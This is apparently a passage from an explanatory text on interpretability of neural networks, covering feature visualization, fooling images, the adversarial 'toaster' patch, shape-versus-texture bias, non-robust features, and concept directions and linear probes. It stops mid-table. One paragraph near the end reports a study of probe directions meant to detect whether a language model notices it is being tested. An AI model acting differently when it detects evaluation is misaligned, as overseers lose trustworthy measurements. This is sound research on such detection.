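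In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated pictures without a hand-made penalty. They used a classifier trained to keep its answers under small worst-case changes to the pixels. Adjusting pictures to raise one of its class scores produced varied and fairly realistic results, even though the classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A classifier's weights can evidently hold a good deal of information about what a category looks like. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers, because the special training partly replaces the penalty. The starting pictures also helped, because they were random samples with the category's average colours and layout.

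### Dumbbells with arms

When Mordvintsev and colleagues used a neural network to generate images of dumbbells, the images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the training images might never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The arm is good evidence that arm-like shapes raise the network's dumbbell score, because a smoothness penalty would not add an arm. Nearly all the training photographs of dumbbells may have shown someone lifting them, in which case the labels would not have trained the network to separate the dumbbell from the arm. The drawings don't show whether the network would miss a dumbbell on a rack or label a bare arm "dumbbell". We would have to test it on photographs of each.

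Newer drawings show similar associations. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) drew the three neurons most relevant to a classifier's "pineapple" label. The neurons seemed to detect groups of fruit, which appear in many of the training pictures.

### High confidence in unrecognisable pictures

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that a classifier would label with high confidence, without requiring the pictures to look natural. Their main classifier was AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. An evolutionary algorithm altered pictures at random and, for each label, kept the picture to which the classifier had given that label with the highest confidence so far.

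When every pixel could vary separately, the pictures looked like television static. The network's median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but for 45 categories the search found static that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence. A second version of the search built pictures from regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the network's median confidence in these was 88.11%, about the same as for natural photographs, but people would still not have recognised most of the objects. People who used the same method to breed pictures by eye had made some that both humans and the network could recognise, so the method itself didn't prevent the pictures from being recognisable.

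Nguyen and colleagues also repeated Simonyan and colleagues' gradient search and reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Adding a penalty made the images easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence, so making an image recognisable evidently requires accepting a lower score.

Many of the patterned pictures make some sense once you know the label. The "starfish" has orange on blue, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. The search only has to produce features that separate one label from the other 999, so it can leave out everything else the object normally has. It can also repeat those features. When the researchers deleted some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had counted as extra evidence.

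A confidence of 99% may sound like a judgement that the picture is an excellent starfish, but it only compares labels. If the 999 other labels each score 0, a starfish score of 11.5 is enough:

e^11.5 / (e^11.5 + 999) ≈ 0.99

Adding 50 to all 1,000 scores would leave this figure unchanged. AlexNet also has no label for "none of these". Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible pictures among its labels, while photographs occupy only a small part of that space. The region labelled "starfish" can extend far beyond any photograph of a starfish, and confidence can be very high deep inside it.

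These regions partly reflect the training data, not only the quirks of one network. AlexNet gave the same label as InceptionV1 to 20.7% of the pictures evolved for InceptionV1, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. In one case, retraining with 9,000 fooling images added under a separate label cut the median confidence that new searches could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. But a network for handwritten digits was still easy to fool after 15 rounds of the same kind of retraining.

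### The toaster sticker

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) showed that a printed object could have a similar effect. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the ImageNet classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a sticker on the table, with the banana still in view, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) describes the sticker as a "deep net toaster", which need not look like a toaster to people.

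Brown and colleagues tested how reliably the sticker worked by inserting it digitally at random places in ImageNet photographs, 400 for each sticker size. It was far more effective than a picture of a real toaster inserted the same way. The printed sticker also had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a significant part of the image.

Brown and colleagues believe that the sticker works because each training photograph has only one correct label, so the network must learn to pick out the most salient object. The network may still have detected the banana. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so once "toaster" has 99%, at most 1% is left for "banana", however high the banana score is. The experiment is more informative about toasters, because it shows that the network responds to something in the sticker more strongly than it does to a toaster.

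### Extreme pictures and typical ones

The picture with the highest banana score need not look like a typical banana, just as the tallest adult in a city is not of typical height. Subtracting a penalty from the score doesn't entirely solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues show that maximising the score minus a penalty finds the most probable picture under a certain probability distribution. In high dimensions, that picture can be very unlike the usual samples. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels varies independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve. The most probable picture is plain grey, but practically every picture drawn from the distribution is speckled.

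A single drawing can also mislead about how varied a category is. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a neuron whose drawing looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the program had to make several different drawings, some had no eyes, and the neuron was found to respond mostly to fur texture. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. However, requiring the drawings to differ can add unrelated details to them.

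The same difficulty affects the idea that a network's pattern of a banana is a template. A one-layer classifier has only one template per label, so its banana template has to be a compromise between green and yellow bananas, and between those that curve left and those that curve right. Deep networks also use templates, in a precise sense. For any one picture, some units output zero and the others pass on their weighted sums. If we hold fixed which units do which, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of the pixels for each label, plus a constant. The banana score is therefore the picture's match with a template, plus that constant. *Mad Max* (2018) concludes from this that deep networks are "Template Matching Machines".

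However, the template depends on the picture. A yellow banana on its side and a green one standing upright switch off different units, so the network compares them with different templates. The weights store a way of producing all these templates, and no single one has to cover every pose and ripeness. The mathematics is still template matching, but there is no single stored banana that the network compares with every photograph.

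### Whether drawings and photographs take the same path

A drawing and a photograph could both get a high banana score while activating quite different units in earlier layers. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this in InceptionV1 by comparing activations layer by layer. On its scale, 1 is the usual similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between drawings and photographs of the same category was close to 0. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to a drawing for "cat" than to photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

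Differences in the earliest layers would matter little, since a drawing can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. The mismatch is more serious because it continues into layers that respond to parts of objects. A drawing may therefore show one way to raise the banana score but not how the network recognises bananas in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also built a network in which a unit's drawing was unrelated to what the unit responded to in photographs. One unit responded to feathers, but its drawing showed a doughnut. Altering every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They then proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the pictures that activate a unit most and least isn't enough to guarantee a useful prediction of its response to any other picture.

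The proof rules out a guarantee, but drawings can still be informative in practice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked ten people which of two photographs would strongly activate a given part of InceptionV1. People were right 82% of the time when they were shown drawings as a guide, compared with 50% for guessing. They were faster, and right 92% of the time, when the guide was a set of strongly activating photographs. The test used photographs with very high and very low activations to make the task as easy as possible, so both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary photographs.

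One response is to start from a photograph instead of noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does this and penalises large changes to the network's intermediate activations. The resulting pictures follow much the same path through the network as photographs of the category, but they can mislead in another way. Raising the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph adds bus-like details, even though the network detected nothing like a bus in the original.

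### Current practice

Researchers still draw preferred inputs but increasingly check the drawings against real images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always using drawings alongside photographs, and using them to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares drawings with real examples. *SALVE* (2025) applies the drawing method to features found by a sparse autoencoder, with penalties for large pixel values and total variation.

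Görgün and colleagues tested several drawing methods by checking whether classifiers gave each drawing its intended label. The classifiers were the ResNet50 that had guided the drawing and CLIP, which had not been involved in it.

| Pictures | Correct label from the ResNet50 | Correct label from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs the ResNet50 labels correctly | 100%, by selection | 69.1% |
| The method of *Feature Visualization* | 21.3% | 6.7% |
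| MACO, a 2023 method | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |

A picture made to raise one label's score often gets another label because these older methods raise the raw score, and another label's score can rise further. VITAL instead adjusts a picture until its activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those of real photographs of the category. In a study with 58 participants, people also found its pictures easier to understand. But these pictures are weaker evidence of what the network has stored, because some of their resemblance to a banana comes from the banana photographs that guided the search.

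Zhou and colleagues use an image generator to sample natural-looking pictures, favouring those that activate the chosen feature, rather than search for the picture that activates it most. Human raters scored how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.92 for this method and 1.92 for MACO. A preference for natural-looking pictures can hide unnatural ones that the network also responds to, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and the toaster sticker is one of those unnatural pictures.

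## A cat with the skin of an elephant

Ordinary photographs that show the outline of a cat nearly always show its fur too. A network that had learned only outlines and a network that had learned only fur could therefore give the training pictures the same labels and have the same loss. Category labels underdetermine what a network learns because many rules fit all the labelled pictures and disagree only about pictures missing from the collection, just as the two banana shoppers disagree only about green bananas. To find out which rule a network follows, researchers have to make some of the missing pictures.

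### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one category and the texture of another. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, like the fruit classifier.) They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. An animal's texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. For bottles, they used pictures filled with bottles.

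A method called style transfer then combined a photograph with a texture. The program adjusts a picture's pixels so that its activations in an image classifier match those of the cat photograph, which preserves the layout. It also tries to match the correlations between units, taken over the whole picture, to those of the elephant skin. These correlations record which details occur together but not where, so they carry over the wrinkled surface without the elephant's outline. The researchers made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 1,280. They excluded from the results the 80 pictures in which the two categories were the same.

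Ten people and four networks judged the pictures. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. An answer could name the shape category, the texture category or neither, and the score ignores the last kind:

share of shape choices = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Judge | Share of shape choices |
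|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures | 81% |

People nearly always chose the shape, while all four standard networks chose the texture more often than the shape. ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and no kind of cat was among its three most probable labels.

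The last row of the table shows that this tendency doesn't come from the architecture alone. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A cat and a truck could now have the same brushwork, so surface detail no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures mostly classified images by shape. When it was tested on ordinary photographs, the right label was among its five most probable 82.6% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted pictures.

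A further comparison suggests why networks trained on ordinary photographs rely on texture. One network could use only patches nine pixels square and could not relate distant parts of a picture. When trained and tested on ordinary photographs, it had the right label among its top five 70.0% of the time, but when trained and tested on repainted pictures, it did so 10.0% of the time. Small patches of ordinary photographs evidently contain enough information to label many of them correctly, so, as Geirhos and colleagues suggest, training may not lead a network to learn much besides texture.

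### Removing one property at a time

A network's choice between conflicting shape and texture may not reveal which one it depends on in an ordinary photograph, where they agree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also raise three objections to the pictures and the procedure. The textures contained pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines. They filled the background as well as the object, so the texture category covered more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

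Good evidence supports the second objection. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled pictures did, although masking changes nothing inside the network.

Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories, weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. They broke up the overall shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shapes, such as the parts of an object. Twenty people did the same task, this time by clicking on words.

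| Accuracy kept | Overall shape broken | Local shape broken | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older kind of network relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture. But the comparison is uneven because, by their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The 79.5% figure therefore shows that ResNet-50 can perform well with half the texture, but it might do much worse with none. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet.

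The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Each wrinkle on an elephant's flank is a small contour, and together the wrinkles form a texture. The conflict picture contains many of these contours, so a network that depends on small contours would probably answer "elephant". It would also fail when a shuffle cuts small contours apart. Whether the older networks rely on texture or on small contours, they depend heavily on fine detail and make little use of a cat's whole outline.

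The features a network relies on also depend on the images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture relied more on texture when trained on satellite images and more on colour when trained on medical images.

Kim, Lee and colleagues object to the score itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026). A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same share of shape choices as one that names them in 80% and 20%, though the second is far better at using both. Many of the conflict pictures are also hard to read. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, people's agreement was 0.73 on the shapes but only 0.29 on the textures.

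Kim and colleagues' replacement test uses images of pure shape and pure texture, and scores a network by how high it ranks the right label among all its labels. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture falls from 0.77 to 0.49, which is almost no preference. But they chose ten categories for their distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten for their distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The test shows that ResNet-50 can use each property where it is most informative, but not which one it uses for cats, which have both.

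### Shape preference in newer models

Models trained with language tend to follow shape more often. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original conflict pictures to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Most chose the shape between 53% and 74% of the time, compared with about 60% for CLIP. Depending on how the question was worded, one model chose the shape between 49% and 72% of the time. People whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore the shape and name the texture still chose the shape about 70% of the time.

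Kim and colleagues found a clear shape preference both in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, a large model trained on pictures without labels. According to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), models that learn to generate pictures also lean much more towards shape than traditional classifiers. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still mostly follow texture, but that adding language to their training shifts them markedly towards shape. Other changes to training have a similar effect. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) imitates the development of human sight, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses signals that resemble edges. The latter describes its result only as a shift in preference, because a network may still rely on texture when nothing conflicts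 with it.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) tested current vision-language models on seven other conflicts. The one closest to shape against texture combines the blurred, large-scale content of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the large-scale object 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0%. Two Gemma 4 models chose the fine detail more often. So even current models give fine detail more weight than people do, at least in pictures like these.

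Another test put a written word over a picture of something else. People named the object 67.5% of the time. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate rose from 29.4% for the smallest model to 96.5% for the largest. When the researchers asked specifically about the object or the word, all four models they tested gave the requested answer at least 96% of the time. So a model's answer to a neutral question can leave out a property it has detected. The answer also depends on the picture. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used a simple line drawing of a cat with "DOG" written on it, and six of seven models answered "Dog" in all 50 trials.

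### Recognising cats after training on dogs

People can see texture, even if they rarely rely on it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that networks also use signals that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a network's output. A change too small to notice can make a classifier label a dog as a cat. Many researchers had regarded this as a malfunction.

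Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after someone makes the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

average of the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

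A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It predicts the label in untouched pictures, but a tiny change can reverse it.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The permitted change had a total length of 0.5, which is about 0.009 per number if spread evenly. No one would notice that, but a weighted sum with weights of +1 and −1 could shift by about 28 if all the changes pushed it the same way. The researchers proceeded as follows:

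1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they drew a label at random. Suppose that a picture of a dog drew "cat".
3. They used backpropagation to adjust the dog's pixels in 100 small steps, within the limit, so that the classifier read it as a cat. To a person it still looked like the same dog.
4. They stored the altered dog under the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network on the altered pictures and new labels alone, then tested it on untouched photographs with their true labels.

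To a person, the new training pictures would look randomly labelled. Yet the network trained on them correctly labelled 63.3% of the unaltered test photographs. Guessing would get 10% right, and normal training gave 95.3%. In the same test with larger ImageNet pictures in nine categories, accuracy was 87.9%.

The second network could recognise real cats, so untouched photographs of cats must contain the same faint signal, and more strongly than photographs of other things do. The signal must therefore be a regularity of the data, though not one that people use. If the alterations had only exploited an accident in the first network's weights, the second network would have learned nothing about real cats from them.

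The alterations might also have added a trace of something visibly catlike, which the second network could have learned instead. A second version of the experiment makes this unlikely. It gave each category the label of the next one in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat was labeled "deer". A network that learned from the visible birds would call real birds cats. The trained network gave the true label to 43.7% of the unaltered photographs and the shifted label to only 16.2%, so it had mostly followed the faint signal even though the visible properties were a reliable guide during training. When the researchers made the alterations with a classifier trained to resist small changes, the result reversed, and the network gave the true label to 5.8% of the photographs and the shifted label to 65.5%.

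Not every adversarial example contains such a signal. The computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran made alterations designed to fool one network but not others, and found that they couldn't be used to train a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't use features of the data "adversarial bugs", and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. A network that mistakes an altered dog for a cat therefore hasn't necessarily found a real regularity, and the evidence that it has comes from retraining.

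A regularity in cat photographs may also come from the way people frame them or the way software compresses the files, rather than from cats. The retrained networks still correctly labelled 55% and 44% of the pictures in CIFAR-10.1, a separately assembled test set, so the signal isn't peculiar to the original test pictures. But both collections could share a quirk of how people make and select photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues for a theory of such artifacts. It also reports that people could guess, well above chance, which labels computers had given to most of the adversarial images in one study, so at least some of what networks respond to is not wholly foreign to us.

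### The wrong concept, or a good predictor of the label

One could conclude that these networks have the wrong concept of a cat, since wrinkled skin doesn't turn a cat into an elephant and an invisible change doesn't turn a dog into a cat. Ilyas and colleagues favour another reading, in which training lowers the loss by using whatever predicts the label, and a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". On this view the network predicts the label well, and its training didn't require it to use the same properties as people do.

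The accuracy figures support this reading. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist small changes labelled 90.8% of untouched photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for an ordinary one, so ignoring the faint signals probably lowers accuracy. The elephant-skinned cat is also weaker evidence of error than it seems. Geirhos and colleagues told people there was no right or wrong answer, so "cat" is what people usually call such a picture, not an established correct label.

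The repainted ImageNet pictures are different because each has the label of the photograph it came from, so the ordinary ResNet-50 failed at its own task when it got most of them wrong. Its rule predicted labels reliably only for pictures like those it was trained on. The second reading therefore better describes what training produces, but it leaves out much of what people mean when they say that a network has learned what a cat is, because they expect it to keep recognizing cats when the pictures change.

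How far a network meets that expectation depends on its training. CLIP kept almost the same share of its accuracy as people did under each of Burgert and colleagues' changes to the pictures. That is a reason to trust its labels when a picture loses some texture or colour, though writing in the picture can still mislead it.

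## Zebras and stripes: finding a concept's direction from labelled examples

Altering a photograph can show which properties a classifier's output depends on, but not where in the network those properties are represented. Suppose we want to know whether a network that recognises zebras has a direction for stripes. "Striped" isn't one of its labels, so there are no output weights for it. We can instead collect photographs of striped things and of other things, record the activations each one produces in some layer, and find the direction that best separates the two groups.

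### The difference of means

The simplest method subtracts one group's average activations from the other's. Take a layer with two units, three pictures of bananas and three other pictures:

| Pictures | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | (3, 1), (4, 0), (5, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Others | (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) | (1, 2) |

The direction is (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1). The first banana picture scores 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8, and the other two score 12 and 13. The remaining three pictures score −1, 0 and 4. The midpoint of the two means, (2.5, 1.5), scores 6. With 6 as the threshold, all six pictures fall on the correct side.

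Suppose the first unit responds mostly to yellow and the second to roundness, and nothing in the other three pictures was yellow. A picture of a lemon produces (5, 6), which scores 3 × 5 − 6 = 9, so it counts as a banana. The direction gives yellow three times the weight of roundness because yellow was the main difference between the bananas and those three pictures.

If we add the lemon to the non-bananas, their mean becomes (2, 3) and the direction becomes (2, −2), so yellowness and roundness now have equal weight. The threshold becomes 2. The bananas score 4, 8 and 6, the original three non-bananas score −2, −4 and 0, and the lemon scores −2.

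If we compared the bananas only with lemons like this one, the direction would be (−1, −5) and the threshold −22. That separates bananas from lemons, but the three original non-bananas score −5, −16 and −12, so they would all count as bananas. The network and the banana pictures are the same in each case, so the direction's meaning changes only because of the comparison pictures.

### The linear probe

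The difference of means does not depend on how the activations in each group are spread around their average. If the lemon had produced (6, 4), for example, the direction would have been (1.75, −1.5). The lemon would score 4.5 and one of the bananas only 3.75, so no threshold could separate the bananas from the other four pictures. A threshold could separate them along the direction (2, −3), because the bananas score 3, 8 and 4, the lemon scores 0, and the rest score below 0.

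A linear probe finds such a direction by training. It turns the activation vector h into a probability that the property is present,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and training adjusts w and b to lower the loss on the labelled examples, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The direction is w. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, describe this and the difference of means as the two standard methods for finding concept directions in language models.

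Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, which makes it easy to fit a probe too closely to its examples. If there are no more examples than units, a probe can nearly always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore measure a probe's accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on.

### Stripes and the zebra score

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to know whether a stripes direction affects the zebra score. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for striped pictures from its activations for random pictures. Their "concept activation vector" is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. "Concept" here means a property that a person has chosen and illustrated with examples.

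Let h be the activations that one zebra photograph produces in the layer, z(h) the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them, and v the stripes vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is

S = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [z(h + εv) − z(h)] / ε = ∇z(h) · v

Here the gradient ∇z(h) lists how much each activation, rather than each pixel, affects the score. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step in the stripes direction would raise the zebra score. If the gradient for another photograph is (1, −2), then S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, and the same step would lower the score.

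To get a result for zebras in general, Kim and colleagues calculate

share = (zebra photographs with S > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

If S is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the share is 0.9. The share depends only on the sign of S, so a tiny effect in every photograph gives the same share as a large one.

In InceptionV1, stripes mattered more to the zebra score than the other textures tested. For "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept and found that arms mattered most, which agrees with the drawings of dumbbells with arms attached.

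They also tested the method on networks whose behaviour they could check another way. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. A network that relied on the captions should do badly on pictures without them. By this measure, the networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, however reliable the captions were, but sometimes relied on the caption for cucumbers. The shares the method produced closely matched both results.

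A set of unrelated pictures also produces a vector, and that vector can have a high share by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each vector, typically 500 times, against different batches of random pictures, and kept it only if its shares consistently differed from 0.5. In one layer of InceptionV1, some vectors for "dotted" had a high share for zebras. The test removed them, and among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

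This check detects unstable directions, but a stable direction can still be mislabelled. If every striped picture in the collection also showed something red, retraining against new random pictures would keep producing a vector for red stripes.

### What the examples add to the direction

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem entanglement. A vector labelled "striped" is entangled with red if red pictures also score higher on it than pictures without red. A test of how stripes affect the zebra score would then include the effect of red without anyone noticing. A vector can also depend on position, for example by representing stripes only on the left of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues found that, in a network that classifies skin lesions, the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a vector meant, as the lemon did in the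 example with two units.

The results can also depend on the whole collection of examples used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained models' predictions using different sets of labelled pictures and got very different explanations. They also found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the categories those concepts were supposed to explain.

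A larger collection doesn't help if all its examples share the same quirk. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies directions meant to show whether a language model detects that it is being tested. Such a direction is usually the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same tasks in every pair.

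The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions calculated from the same pair of framings, but from different halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task gave almost the same direction as the full set. Changing the wording could even reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between size and the usual measure of test awareness ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 depending on how "ordinary use" was worded, even though the announcement of a test stayed the same.

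Twenty-seven percent of the directions' variance was common to all the framings, but a researcher who used only one pair couldn't tell the shared part from the rest.

Individual pictures in the network's own training set seem to matter less. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers, fitted probes for "snake", and estimated which training pictures had contributed most to the probes' outputs. They removed the top 10,000, retrained the classifiers and fitted new probes, which were just as accurate. They conclude that the network learns the concept from a broad range of pictures. However, the new probes were still trained on their own labelled pictures of snakes, and a probe can learn a good deal even from an untrained network.

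### Random labels

A probe is a trained model, so a high accuracy may partly reflect what the probe has learned. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read a word's part-of-speech tag, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on these tags. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising them word by word.

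| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The larger probe is hardly better on the real tags but far better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing accuracy on real and random tags can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had the larger gap between real-tag and random-tag accuracy, 31.4 points against 26.0.

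*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to how Hewitt and Liang built the random task. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the random task it always has the same tag. The best strategy there is therefore pure memorisation, which isn't the case for real language. The paper still agrees that probes need some baseline. The random task shows how much a probe could memorise, but doesn't show how much it memorised when it learned the real tags.

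Researchers now adapt the random labels to test for the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different positions in a model's reasoning to predict which will lead to success. States at some positions lead to success more often than others, so a probe could score well just by inferring the position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled-label versions.

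### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the true labels but replaces the trained network with one with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

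The equivalent test for a probe used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and the language model BERT. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over a sentence and trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They repeated this with 100 copies of BERT whose weights were random. If k of these copies do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (100 + 1)

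The trained model passes at the usual 5% level only if no more than four of the random copies match it. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the trained model's advantage over them grew in the later layers.

A random network can do this well because random weights scramble the input without necessarily destroying the information in it. You can often tell from a review's words whether it is positive, and the average activation may preserve much of that information. The probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that training put information about sentiment into BERT, though the result doesn't show that BERT lacks it.

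Two further tests gave more positive results. For parts of speech, BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. The other test tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The model's word vectors, before any further processing, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model predicted location clearly better than its random copies, so training had added something about geography beyond what was in the word vectors.

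Linear probes can also identify features in untrained image networks. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used pictures of large letters made of small copies of another letter, with the large letter as the shape and the small ones as the texture. Linear probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In a second set of pictures, with coloured shapes, the probes identified the colour perfectly.

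Training the network to label one property made that property easier for the probes to read and the others harder, though still possible. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was much easier to read than shape after training. It had also been easier to read before training. When several rules fit the labels, a network may therefore tend to learn the one that its random starting weights make most accessible.

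### New settings

Even a probe that beats all these baselines may have learned a property that accompanied the intended one in its training examples. Karlekar and colleagues tested this by building a misleading association into the training set. The probe was trained to classify a subject as singular or plural from a language model's activations. In training, 95% of the singular subjects were in simple phrases such as "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural ones were in longer phrases such as "The grandfathers that the father visits". A probe could therefore classify 95% of the training examples correctly from phrase length alone.

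The researchers then tested the directions on phrases with the same association, with no association, and with the association reversed. These are the results for one layer of the model Gemma-2B:

| Method | Same association | No association | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
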